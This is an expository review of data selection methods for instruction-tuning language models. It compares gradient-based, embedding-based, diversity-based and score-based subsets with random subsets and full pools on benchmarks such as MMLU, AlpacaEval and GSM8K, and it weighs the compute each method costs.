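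On LLMBar, training on the full pool clearly beat training on subsets. This is the study's strongest evidence that using a subset can hurt performance, but the test has only 100 questions and no model got more than about 30% right. Guessing between two responses should give 50%, so many of the models' verdicts were probably in a form that the scoring code couldn't parse. Training on the full pool may have improved the format of the model's verdicts more than its judgement.

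### Five random draws from much larger pools

Xia and colleagues suspected that selection methods look good because researchers test them on small pools from a single source. They used two large ones. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million mostly synthetic examples from 16 sources, and their English portion of WildChat has more than 440,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. They trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B on 10,000 examples chosen by each of six methods:

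- LESS, which compares the gradients of candidates with those of sample tasks
- IFD
- SelectIT, which has language models rate the examples and takes their confidence into account
- cross-entropy, which keeps the examples with the highest loss
- DiverseEvol, which repeatedly adds the examples least like those already chosen
- ZIP, which looks for a subset that compresses poorly, a sign that it contains little repetition

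None of these methods needs a stronger outside model as a grader, as AlpaGasus and DEITA do. The study therefore doesn't test DEITA, the only method that had consistently beaten random selection on AlpacaEval. It also doesn't include a judged chat benchmark. It uses MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, IFEval (scored strictly and loosely) and Big-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

No method was significantly better than random, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92. Six methods, two pools and two models make 24 comparisons. The method's average beat all five random draws in five of them, when about four would be expected by chance. It lost to all five draws in ten comparisons, when chance again predicts about four, so choosing examples hurt more often than it helped.

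The significance test is weak evidence because it could hardly have detected an improvement. Xia and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks two groups of scores together to check whether one tends to be higher. Ranking a method's seven scores (six test scores and their average) against the 35 from the random runs reproduces their p-values. This ranking mixes benchmarks with very different typical scores. Llama3 gets about 63 on MMLU and 43 on strict IFEval after training on random OpenHermes examples, so a gain of a few points on either barely changes the ranks. The full-pool model leads the random subsets by 4.2 points on average and still gets p ≈ 0.12. A model that narrowly beat all five random runs on every test would get p ≈ 0.18.

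Comparing the averages makes more sense. If random runs vary normally, a sixth run on OpenHermes with Llama3 would exceed the mean of the first five by more than 2.2 points only 5% of the time. For Qwen2 on WildChat, the threshold is 1.1 points. Only two of the 24 results pass their threshold, those for cross-entropy and ZIP with Qwen2 on WildChat. Chance alone would produce about one. The paper's conclusion therefore mostly holds up, although its own test could not establish it.

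DiverseEvol's results with Qwen2 are harder to dismiss as chance. It beat all five random draws on both pools, at both 10,000 and 50,000 examples. A method no better than random would do that once in 1,296 attempts, and with twelve pairs of method and model, the chance that at least one would do so is about 1%. The margins over the best random draw were small, from 0.15 to 1.65 points, and DiverseEvol had no such advantage with Llama3.

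### How close random subsets came to the full pool

The published tables also allow a full-pool comparison that Xia and colleagues don't discuss in detail. These are the OpenHermes results, with the mean of the five random subsets of 10,000 and their range in brackets:

| Test | Llama3-8B: base | Random | All data | Qwen2-7B: base | Random | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 63.2 (62.7–63.8) | 63.9 | 70.2 | 68.2 (67.9–68.9) | 68.5 |
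| GSM8K | 55.1 | 57.2 (53.9–59.7) | 73.2 | 72.4 | 82.6 (81.7–83.5) | 80.1 |
| BBH | 60.9 | 63.1 (60.8–64.7) | 63.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 (59.7–61.9) | 61.4 |
| HumanEval | 37.6 | 45.7 (42.1–49.0) | 46.4 | 55.7 | 62.2 (59.3–64.3) | 63.3 |
| IFEval, strict | 19.4 | 42.6 (39.2–44.6) | 46.4 | 28.8 | 36.1 (33.3–38.1) | 40.9 |
| Average of six scores | 43.2 | 53.0 (51.6–54.0) | 57.2 | 52.9 | 58.1 (57.0–59.3) | 59.7 |

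On MMLU, a model fine-tuned on a random 1% of the pool nearly matches one fine-tuned on the full pool, but both score below the base model. Their similar scores therefore mean that neither gained measurable knowledge from fine-tuning.

Random subsets average lower than the full pool across the benchmarks, by 4.2 points with Llama3 and 1.6 with Qwen2. School maths (GSM8K) accounts for nearly two thirds of the Llama3 gap. OpenHermes includes MetaMath, a large set of rewritten maths problems, and a random sample of 10,000 examples contains only a small part of it. With 50,000 random examples, Llama3's GSM8K score rises to 64.4, about halfway to the full pool's. Qwen2 was already much better at maths and needs only the small sample. Its whole gap comes from IFEval, which the average counts twice.

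The full-pool model also trained for about 23,400 updates, compared with 234 for a subset of 10,000. But longer training alone probably doesn't explain the maths gain. On WildChat, Llama3 trained on the full pool for over 10,000 updates and scored 56.9 on GSM8K, about the same as the random subsets' 56.6.

### Why a score can do worse than chance

Xia and colleagues attribute the strength of random subsets to diversity. A random subset contains every kind of example in roughly the pool's proportions, while selecting by score tends to pick many examples of one kind. To test this, they grouped similar OpenHermes examples into clusters and took the highest-scoring examples from each. Clustering improved the cross-entropy method by 4.9 points on Llama3 and 3.2 on Qwen2. It raised IFD by 2.4 on Llama3 but lowered it by 0.5 on Qwen2, and it hardly changed SelectIT. All eight models trained on these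 clustered selections still scored below the average random subset, so the experiment doesn't show that the scores are useful.

IFD had mostly selected long answers from Alpaca, but the examples it selected from OpenHermes averaged 42 tokens, compared with 354 for the whole pool. Xia and colleagues explain that short texts tend to have very high perplexity. An average over a few tokens also varies more than one over hundreds, so short answers get more extreme scores. Selecting 10,000 examples from a million keeps only the highest 1% of scores, which may be why IFD selected short answers here. Training on these examples cut Qwen2's MMLU score to 56.7, compared with 68.2 for random subsets.

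Clustering the pool and keeping the longest examples in each cluster worked best. With Llama3, this rule averaged 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat, which is 3.2 and 2.2 points above the random mean and more than a lucky draw would easily produce. On WildChat it also beat the full pool by 0.9 points. With Qwen2, it matched random selection on OpenHermes and scored 0.6 points lower on WildChat. At 50,000 examples, the advantage with Llama3 on OpenHermes shrank to 0.2 points. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models benefit most from long texts. Another possibility is that the longest 10,000 examples contain much more training text than a random 10,000, which would matter less as the budget grows.

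Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, measured how well a subset covers its pool by grouping the pool into clusters and comparing the proportion of examples in each cluster between the subset and the pool. Across three multiple-choice datasets and two base models, random subsets always had the best coverage, and better coverage went with higher accuracy (absolute correlations of 0.71 to 0.90). Part of that correlation must come from subset size, because the calculation includes subsets from 1% to 75% of the pool, and a larger subset both resembles the pool more closely and usually trains a better model.

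They then built a method that aims only for coverage. It makes as many clusters as the budget allows examples and takes one at random from each. On the three datasets, which each cover a single kind of task, this did about as well as random selection. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a much more varied mixture, it did slightly better. The base model was OLMo 2 7B, and the table shows MMLU scores by share of the pool:

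| Training set | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.7 |
| Coverage | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 62.6 |
| Variance of gradients, a difficulty score | 61.0 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 61.2 |

Training on all 50,000 examples gave 62.2, which the coverage method roughly matched with 2,500. Only its lead over random selection at 5% is larger than sampling error, and barely so. On the coding test HumanEval, the full set scored 45.9, well above the coverage method's best score of 40.2. Choosing the most difficult example in each cluster instead of a random one did not improve results.

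Some newer papers do report consistent gains over random selection. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) chose 10,000 examples from each of three pools and beat the best of its rivals, which included random selection, by 2–3% on one model and typically 1–2% on another. On an average score of 55, 2% is about one point, which is smaller than the 2.4-point gap between the best and worst of Xia and colleagues' random draws with Llama3 on OpenHermes. Random subsets also don't always do well against the full pool. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), models trained on a random 1% to 15% of Alpaca always did worse than the official Alpaca model.

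### What selection costs

Random selection costs almost nothing, so another method is worth using only if its gains justify its cost. Diddee and Ippolito compared the cost of three methods with that of training on the whole pool for three epochs. The times are for a rented machine with eight GPUs at about $8 an hour, and AlpaGasus's cost is the fee for GPT-3.5.

| Pool | AlpaGasus | IFD | DEITA | Training on everything |
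|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | $4 | 247 min, $32 | 75 min, $10 | 40 min, $5 |
| Alpaca | $13 | 855 min, $111 | 260 min, $34 | 120 min, $16 |
| FLAN | $21 | 1,448 min, $188 | 440 min, $57 | 220 min, $29 |
| Evol-Instruct | $50 | 3,290 min, $427 | 1,000 min, $130 | 1,620 min, $216 |

Selecting data with IFD costs more than training on the full pool for every pool, and selecting with DEITA does for all but Evol-Instruct. AlpaGasus selection costs less, but training on the chosen subset adds to the total. For 10,000 Alpaca examples, it adds about $3, which brings the total to roughly $15.60, about the same as training on the full pool. The subset's size makes little difference to the cost of selection, because a method must score the whole pool to find even its best thousand examples.

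The IFD figures probably reflect the software more than the method. Calculating IFD's losses took 15 minutes per 1,000 examples, while three epochs of training took about 2.3 minutes per 1,000 Alpaca examples, even though training calculates each example's loss three times and also updates the model. An efficient program should make IFD use much less compute than full training, and *Superfiltering*, a 2024 method by Ming Li and colleagues, reduces the compute further by scoring with the small model GPT-2.

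Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, put selection and training into one budget:

$$\max_{S \subseteq D} P(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_{\text{train}}(S) + \sum_{x \in D} C_{\text{score}}(x) \leq K$$

$P$ is the performance after training on subset $S$, $D$ is the pool and $K$ is the total computation available. The first term covers only the subset, while the second covers every example in the pool. Scoring an example by perplexity takes one forward pass, in which the model calculates its predictions. Scoring it by gradients takes the equivalent of about three, as much as training on it once. If the same model does the scoring and the training, gradient scoring therefore takes as much computation as a full epoch of training on the pool.

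Yin and Rush trained over 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, selecting data for MMLU, BBH or IFEval. For the same amount of training, the gradient method LESS gave the best results. When the compute used for scoring was also counted, simple word matching and small embedding models did better for 7B and 13B models. The methods that need more compute were worthwhile at 70B, where a 7B model did the scoring. Yin and Rush estimate that, for these methods to be worthwhile, the trained model should be about five times the size of the scoring model for perplexity and ten times for gradients. Reusing the scores also helps, but with a 7B model LESS had to serve 20 different tasks before it beat the methods that need less compute.

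Those estimates assume the developer already knows which method works. Diddee and Ippolito point out that finding out means paying to test every candidate method. They tried cheaper tests with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but the IFEval results did not correlate usefully with those from full fine-tuning.

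## Choosing data with samples of the benchmark

Most of the selection methods that failed to beat random subsets score examples without any information about the test. Targeted selection uses a few samples of the benchmark to find similar examples in the pool. For MMLU, the samples are usually the five worked examples supplied for each of the 57 subjects, 285 questions in all. The method does not use the test questions themselves.

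A targeted method picks its subset to suit one benchmark, while the full pool is a general mixture. A model trained on the subset could therefore match one trained on the full pool on MMLU, yet learn far less about writing code. Many studies also pick a new subset for every benchmark, so they compare several specialised models with one general model. That comparison is fair for a developer with a single known task, but it is weak evidence that the discarded examples were useless.

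Choosing data with these samples resembles what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call "training on the test task", because the pool examples most like MMLU questions will often be multiple-choice too. It isn't contamination, because the samples come from outside the test set.

### LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, use gradients to find examples that should help with a particular test. If a model with parameters $\theta_t$ takes one training step on a pool example $z$ at learning rate $\eta$, its loss on a benchmark sample $z'$ changes by about

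$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1}) - \ell(z';\theta_t) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla \ell(z';\theta_t),\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Training on the pool example then also lowers the loss on the benchmark sample.

LESS changes this formula in two ways. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step using earlier gradients, so LESS replaces the pool example's gradient with its Adam update $\Gamma$. It also replaces the dot product with the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which ignores their size. Short answers tend to have large gradients, and the dot product strongly favoured them, which led to much worse models. The final score adds up the cosines over $N$ saved checkpoints, each weighted by the average learning rate $\bar\eta_i$ in that epoch:

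$$\text{Inf}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\eta_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(z';\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

The whole method has four steps:

1. Train the base model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and save a checkpoint after each.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the update for every pool example and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compute gradients for the benchmark samples in the same way and average them within each subject.
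4. Score each pool example by the subject it matches best, and keep the top 5%.

The pool had about 270,000 examples from FLAN, Dolly, OpenAssistant and a set of worked reasoning problems. These are the MMLU results, with averages over three seeds for the subsets:

| Base model | Full pool | Random 5% | LESS 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 |
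| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 |

LESS beats the random subset with all three models, but on MMLU it beats the full pool only with Mistral-7B. With Llama-2-7B it closes nearly three quarters of the gap between the random subset and the full pool, finishing 1.4 points below the full pool. Xia and colleagues say that 5% of the data often outperforms all of it, and it does in five of their nine comparisons. Three of those five are on TyDiQA, in which a model finds answers in passages written in nine languages.

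LESS seems to select examples based on more than shared words. Given a Bengali question about a passage, two simpler methods picked Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS picked an English reading-comprehension question. Training on the benchmark samples alone made the models much worse, so the samples can't replace the selected data.

LESS's results depend on which random 5% of the data the model trains on first, called the warm-up set. In *Let the Target Select for Itself*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran LESS with six different warm-up sets and kept everything else the same. The top 500 examples from any two runs overlapped by between 7% and 67%. Models trained on the selected data scored between 57.4 and 62.6 on TyDiQA, compared with 62.3 for the full pool.

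### RDS+ and taking turns

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* tests a simpler method, RDS+, which doesn't need gradients. As a language model reads a text, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. RDS+ takes the hidden states $h_i$ from the final layer and combines them into one weighted average for a text of $L$ tokens:

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

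In a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because each token's hidden state reflects only the text up to that token. RDS+ then measures the cosine similarity between each pool example's weighted average and that of each benchmark sample. The researchers chose this weighting after comparing variants on the same seven tests they use for their results, which gives RDS+ a small advantage. This weighting averaged 46.4, while equal weights averaged 45.8.

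The method still has to turn similarities into a subset, and it does this by round-robin. For a single task, each benchmark sample in turn takes the most similar example left in the pool. If the subset has to serve several tasks, an example's score for a task is its highest similarity to any of that task's samples, and the tasks take turns. In this invented case, the budget is four examples:

| Pool example | GSM8K score | MMLU score | AlpacaEval score |
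|---|---|---|---|
| A. When will two trains meet? | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B. Share 24 apples among 6 children | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| C. Find a price after a 20% discount | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| D. Multiple-choice question on cells | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| E. Write a complaint to a landlord | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

Round-robin selection picks A for GSM8K, D for MMLU, E for AlpacaEval, and then B for GSM8K. Averaging each row would instead select C, B, A and D, leaving out E, the only example that resembles an AlpacaEval prompt. The researchers saw the same imbalance in their real data, where similarities to GSM8K samples were consistently higher than those to AlpacaEval samples. Models trained on subsets picked by round-robin averaged 50.9 on the seven tests, compared with 47.9 for subsets picked by averaging.

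### A subset of 326,000 from 5.8 million

Tülu 2 is an open mixture of about 326,000 instruction examples that researchers put together by hand from larger datasets. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* pools nearly all the examples in those datasets, 5.8 million in total, with about 94% coming from FLAN and Open Orca. The study fine-tunes Llama 2 7B and tests it on MMLU, AlpacaEval, GSM8K, BBH, TyDiQA, the reading test SQuAD and the coding test HumanEval. It uses the first version of AlpacaEval, without the length correction, with 50 prompts as samples and the other 755 as the test.

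In one experiment, the researchers used RDS+ to select 10,000 training examples for each test, based on samples of that test, and trained a separate model on each set. On MMLU, the model trained on RDS+ data scored 47.5 and a model trained on a random subset scored 46.9, a gap within sampling error. On AlpacaEval, which tests chat, the RDS+ model scored 53.5 and the random-subset model scored 15.1.

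Enlarging the pool from 200,000 examples to all 5.8 million raised RDS+'s average over the seven tests from 46.4 to 50.5. The average for random selection barely changed, and the average for IFD, which favours examples whose instructions do little to predict the answer, fell from 38.7 to 35.8. A larger pool contains more close matches to any particular test, but also more odd examples that get extreme difficulty scores.

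The main experiment trains one model on one subset for all seven tests. With 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, RDS+ averaged 50.9, within 0.1 point of training on the full pool. With more than a million examples, it did better than full-pool training.

Selection was necessary for this result, because a random subset of the same size averaged only 44.5. A second random baseline, which draws equally from each source dataset until the smaller ones run out, averaged 47.5. Keeping FLAN and Open Orca from dominating the subset therefore provides nearly half of RDS+'s 6.4-point advantage over plain random selection, without scoring any examples.

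The study reports only an average for the full-pool model, so the match doesn't show whether the two models tie on MMLU or AlpacaEval individually. The models also differ in training length, since the study's two epochs take about 90,900 updates on the full pool and 5,100 on the subset.

### The same subset on chat and on knowledge

The averages hide large differences between tests. In this table, the subsets for Llama 2 7B each have 326,000 examples, as many as the Tülu 2 mixture. The subsets for Llama 3.1 8B each have 939,000, as many as the mixture for Tülu 2's successor, Tülu 3, and come from an enlarged Tülu 3 pool of 4.8 million. "Arena-Hard" means that RDS+ selected examples similar to Arena-Hard's prompts and used no samples from the seven tests.

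| Base model and training set | MMLU | AlpacaEval | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B: random | 52.2 | 33.9 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced by source | 51.5 | 43.2 | 47.5 |
| IFD | 45.7 | 57.4 | 35.7 |
| Tülu 2 mixture | 50.0 | 54.4 | 49.5 |
| RDS+, seven tests | 50.2 | 45.6 | 50.9 |
| RDS+, Arena-Hard | 48.1 | 59.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: random | 61.6 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Random, balanced by source | 62.1 | 72.4 | 74.7 |
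| Tülu 3 mixture | 62.2 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| RDS+, seven tests | 62.5 | 80.2 | 76.1 |
| RDS+, Arena-Hard | 57.0 | 84.5 | 67.3 |

The IFD subset scores 3 points higher than the Tülu 2 mixture on AlpacaEval and 4.3 points lower on MMLU. The AlpacaEval gap is within the sampling error of ±5 points for 755 prompts, so the two training sets roughly tie on chat. The MMLU gap is far outside its sampling error of ±1.2 points. A paper that reported only AlpacaEval could fairly say that IFD matched the hand-made mixture.

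IFD picked a large share of ShareGPT conversations, and the researchers note that training on answers from GPT models improves AlpacaEval scores. IFD's low average comes partly from SQuAD, where the IFD model scored 17.0 and the Tülu 2 model scored 86.9. SQuAD scoring compares the model's words with a short reference answer, and in pilot runs the researchers found that models often lost marks for giving the right answer in too many words. The same wordiness may have helped the IFD model on AlpacaEval.

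The split is wider on Llama 3.1, where the subset selected with Arena-Hard prompts scores 12.6 points higher than the Tülu 3 mixture on AlpacaEval but 5.2 points lower on MMLU and 6 points lower on average. The other RDS+ subset, which differs only in the sample prompts used to select it, beats the Tülu 3 mixture by 2.8 points on average.

On Llama 2, random selection scores 2 points higher on MMLU than RDS+, even though RDS+ chose its data using MMLU samples. Practice with the multiple-choice format could explain the gap, because a random subset of this pool is almost entirely FLAN and Open Orca, which draw on other benchmarks' training questions. RDS+ has a higher average score than the Tülu 2 mixture, but that lead depends on GSM8K, where RDS+ scores 35.2 and the mixture scores 22.7. Without GSM8K, the mixture would have the higher average, 53.9 against 53.5.

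The Llama 3.1 experiments didn't train a model on all 4.8 million examples. They only compare different selections of 939,000 examples, so they can't show whether a subset of that size matches the full pool. Both random subsets averaged more than a point above the official Tülu 3 mixture, so beating a hand-made mixture is weaker evidence for a selection method than it appears.

### When selection repays its compute

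Like other scoring methods, RDS+ has to run a model over the whole pool, however few examples it keeps. The researchers estimate the total cost in floating-point operations, for a model with $N$ parameters, a pool of $P$ examples, a subset of $D$ and 2,048 tokens per example:

$$C = \underbrace{2 \cdot 2048 \cdot 2NP}_{\text{scoring}} + \underbrace{2 \cdot 2048 \cdot 6ND}_{\text{two epochs of training}}$$

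For the pool of 5.8 million, scoring costs as much as training on $P/3$, or 1.9 million, examples. The formula gives these totals:

| Examples kept | Cost relative to a random subset of the same size | Share of the cost of training on the full pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 195 times | 34% |
| 326,000 | 6.9 times | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 times | 51% |
| 2,500,000 | 1.8 times | 76% |

The subset that matches the full pool therefore uses 6% of the data but 39% of the compute. For the same compute, a developer could train on 2.3 million random examples. The researchers found that beyond about 326,000 examples, RDS+ beat balanced random selection by about two points on average while using less compute.

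These estimates probably overstate the compute RDS+ needs. The formula appears to count the scoring pass twice, and with a single pass the 326,000-example run would take 22% of the full-pool compute. A smaller model can also be used for scoring. Eight models averaged 61.9 when trained on data selected with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, compared with 63.0 when the data was selected with Llama 2 7B. Nayak and colleagues used even smaller models with LESS, selecting data for Llama 2 7B with models of 135 million parameters. Data selected with two of these models matched or beat random selection on all five of their tests, though data selected with a third model of similar size often did no better than random.

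LESS takes much more compute than RDS+. For its original pool of 270,000 examples, computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 processor, and the warm-up took another six. A developer can reuse the stored gradients for a new task and pick a subset in less than a minute. But LESS required too much compute for the RDS+ team to run it on 5.8 million examples.

By Yin and Rush's estimates, LESS needs about 190 times the compute of a small embedding model to score the same pool, and nearly twice the compute of training Llama 2 7B on that pool for one epoch. Their rules for how much larger the trained model should be than the scoring model come from fitting this curve:

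$$P(k) = P_0 + (\bar P - P_0)\Big(1 - e^{-\lambda\, C(k)/C(|\mathcal D|)}\Big)$$

Here $P_0$ is the untuned model's score, $\bar P$ is the score after one epoch on the full pool, and $\lambda$ measures how much a method gains from its compute. $C(k)$ is the compute used to select and train on $k$ examples, and $C(|\mathcal D|)$ is the same quantity for the whole pool. The curve assumes that no subset can beat the full pool, but RDS+ beat it with more than a million examples, so the curve may underestimate the benefit of selection on large pools of mixed quality.

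### Budgets of 0.5% to 5%

A method that ranks examples one at a time can fill a small budget with near-copies of the same good example. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, address this with a method called QSGS. It starts from gradient scores like those of LESS and then picks examples one by one. The next pick is the example $x$ with the highest value of

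$$\text{Rel}(x) - 2\lambda \sum_{x' \in S} w(x, x')$$

where $\text{Rel}(x)$ is its total similarity to the benchmark samples, $S$ is the set chosen so far, $w$ is the similarity between two pool examples and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. QSGS then adds up to ten synthetic examples to cover whatever the chosen set still lacks, so the result isn't strictly a subset.

On the 270,000-example pool from the LESS experiments, Llama-2-7B had these MMLU scores. The full pool gives 51.6.

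| Budget | Random | LESS | QSGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (13,500 examples) | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| 1% (2,700) | 45.9 | 46.3 | 48.5 |
| 0.5% (1,350) | 45.0 | 45.2 | 47.9 |

At a 5% budget, QSGS scores within half a point of the full pool. LESS loses nearly all of its advantage over random selection when the budget shrinks to 1%, while QSGS keeps a lead of 2.6 to 2.9 points at the two smallest budgets. This is consistent with the explanation that repetition hurts more in a smaller set. At 0.5%, the diversity penalty accounts for most of the gain, since QSGS without its synthetic examples scores 47.4.

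With Mistral-7B, QSGS at 0.5% scores 60.4, the same as the full pool, while a random subset scores 57.0. With Llama-3-8B, it scores 68.3, about two points below the full pool's 70.4. The full-pool scores for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B are identical to those in the LESS paper on all three benchmarks, so Zhao and colleagues probably took them from there. If so, any difference in training or evaluation between the two studies would affect the comparison with the full pool. They also tested different settings for QSGS on MMLU, which may have raised its scores slightly.

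### The missing baseline

None of these MMLU tables includes the untuned base model. Nayak and colleagues criticise this omission in the literature on targeted selection, because without the untuned score readers can't tell whether a subset taught the model anything. Other papers report about 46.6 to 46.9 on MMLU for Llama-2-7B before tuning. If those figures apply here, training on 1,350 examples chosen by QSGS improved the model by about one point, and training on 1,350 random ones made it worse. For Mistral-7B, *Long Is More for Alignment* reports 63.6 before tuning, three points above the score at which QSGS and the full pool tie. Different evaluation code may explain that gap, or both training sets may have lowered the model's score by the same amount.

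Yang and colleagues do include the untuned model. Their own method, TACS, trains the base model briefly on the benchmark samples and keeps the pool examples whose loss falls most as a result, relative to where it started. They used Llama-3.2-3B and four separate pools, and the table gives averages over the pools:

| Test | Untuned | Full pool | Random | LESS | TACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.2 | 54.4 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
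| BBH | 48.6 | 47.3 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 47.9 |
| TyDiQA | 42.0 | 52.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 60.9 |

On MMLU, TACS beats the full pool by 1.7 points, but random selection achieves most of that gain, and the untuned model scores at least as high as any of the tuned ones. On TyDiQA, tuning clearly helps, and the targeted subsets beat both the random subset and the full pool by wide margins. Targeted selection seems most useful when the base model still has a lot to learn about the task and the pool contains examples that teach it.

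Nayak and colleagues saw the same problem on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The untuned Qwen3-4B scored higher than its tuned versions, perhaps because the pool contained nothing new for it or because test questions had leaked into its pretraining data. They left out MMLU because they consider it too saturated to show clear trends, and AlpacaEval because of the cost of the judge model.

Their main experiments separate two choices that earlier papers had mixed together: how to measure similarity and how to use it to pick examples. They selected 500 to 10,000 examples from about 200,000 in the Tülu 2 pool. Of the similarity measures, only LESS's gradients reliably predicted the model's loss on the benchmark samples. But a lower loss did not always mean a better score. When they used each measure to choose 500 examples from among those it ranked closest, the examples chosen with a small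 embedding model gave better results than LESS's on four of five tests, despite a higher loss.

LESS's original picking rule, which ranks examples by their single best match, was usually the weakest, probably because it picked examples that matched only some of the benchmark samples. Round-robin worked better when the selected set was small. These rankings did not hold on Dolci Instruct, the newer mixture used to train Olmo 3, where RDS+ and the embedding model often matched or beat LESS on three of the five tests and no picking rule was consistently best.

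## Fifty thousand Tülu 3 examples against all 939,000

Tülu 3 is harder to match than Alpaca because its creators had already selected the examples. The Allen Institute for AI combined public datasets with new examples that GPT-4o wrote for mathematics, coding and precise instruction following. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) says the institute also removed examples that shared a run of eight tokens with a benchmark question, and reports a total of 939,344 examples.

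Tülu 3 should have fewer of the wrong and very short answers that made Alpaca easy to beat. Cutting it to a subset could also do more harm, because the mixture covers many skills and each needs its own examples. A random sample of such a varied mixture may be unbalanced, as Pandia and colleagues argue, which leaves more room for a selection method to help. In the RDS+ experiments, though, random samples from a larger pool did slightly better than Tülu 3, so it isn't the best possible mixture.

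### How MIG picks its 5%

Chen and colleagues designed MIG, short for "maximizing information gain", to balance the quality of the examples against their variety:

1. #InsTag's labelling model gives each example tags such as "story write" or "medical advice". For Tülu 3, MIG uses 4,531 different tags.
2. DEITA's scoring models rate each example.
3. A program links any two tags whose names have a similarity of at least 0.9. Linked tags share information, so an example about algebra may also count partly towards arithmetic.
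4. Starting from an empty set, the program repeatedly adds the example that most increases the set's total information, until it has 50,000.

The total information in a set $D$ is

$$E(D) = \sum_{k} \Big(\Big[A \sum_{i \in D} s_i v_i\Big]_k\Big)^{0.8}$$

$s_i$ is the score of example $i$, and $v_i$ is a list with a 1 for each tag the example has and a 0 for every other tag. The matrix $A$ spreads information between linked tags, and the outer sum is over all tags $k$. Because the exponent is below 1, each further example with the same tag adds less.

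Suppose "algebra" already has 100 units of information, "story write" has 10, and the two tags aren't linked. An example with a score of 10 adds 3.2 to the total if it is about algebra and 4.7 if it is a story. An algebra example would need a score of about 15 to add as much as the story.

Picking examples greedily guarantees at least 63% of the highest total that any set of the same size could reach. But this guarantee applies to tags and scores, not directly to the quality of the trained model.

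Chen and colleagues trained three base models on MIG's 50,000 examples. For two of them, they also report results for a model trained on the full pool, which in Llama's case is the official Tülu 3 model. CompassJudger-1-32B again judged the chat tests. The last column is the paper's overall average, which gives equal weight to six automatically scored tests and three chat tests.

| Base model and training set | MMLU | ARC | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Overall |
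|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all 939,000 | 65.77 | 69.15 | 8.94 | 6.86 | 53.59 |
| Random 50,000 | 63.86 | 74.24 | 8.57 | 7.06 | 51.81 |
| MIG, 50,000 | 64.44 | 80.00 | 14.66 | 7.32 | 55.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all 939,000 | 75.15 | 90.51 | 9.07 | 7.04 | 57.74 |
| Random 50,000 | 73.81 | 85.42 | 10.56 | 7.18 | 57.32 |
| MIG, 50,000 | 73.85 | 90.51 | 11.80 | 7.54 | 59.81 |

On MMLU, the full pool beats MIG by 1.3 points with both base models, slightly more than sampling error would explain, and MIG does no better than the random subset. MIG does better in chat. With Llama, its model won 118 of AlpacaEval's 805 comparisons, while the full-pool model won 72. With Qwen, the counts were 95 and 73, a gap that chance could explain, as it could the MT-Bench gaps of about half a point. The official Llama model scores 83.4 on GSM8K, a test of school maths, well above MIG's 72.0.

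MIG's overall lead of 1.7 points over the official model depends on how long the model was trained on the subset. Chen and colleagues tried three set sizes and three epoch counts, and chose 50,000 examples and three epochs because that combination scored best. After two epochs on the same 50,000 examples, the model averaged 52.9, below the official model's 53.6. They also chose the number of tags, the similarity threshold and the strength of sharing by comparing results on these tests, but they report no similar search for the full pool.

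### H-MSAE on three sizes of Qwen3

*H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, November 2026) is the most recent comparison of subset, random and full data on all four benchmarks. It replaces MIG's tags with features that a sparse autoencoder learns by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a list of numbers using only a few features from a large set.

In H-MSAE, Qwen3-8B turns each conversation into 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, and the method keeps at most 64 active ones per conversation. The autoencoder is also trained to rebuild the numbers using only its first 1,024 features, and using only its first 4,096 features. This pushes broad topics into the early features and finer distinctions into the later ones. A broad feature becomes the parent of a finer one if it is active in most of the same conversations, and covering the finer feature then also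 counts towards its parent.

The rest of the method resembles MIG. H-MSAE gives more weight to examples that DEITA's quality scorer rates highly, gives less credit for each further example with the same feature, and selects the set with a greedy algorithm. It also sets quotas for examples of different lengths. Selecting 50,000 examples took 7.4 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 36.6 hours for MIG, including 28.5 hours of tagging.

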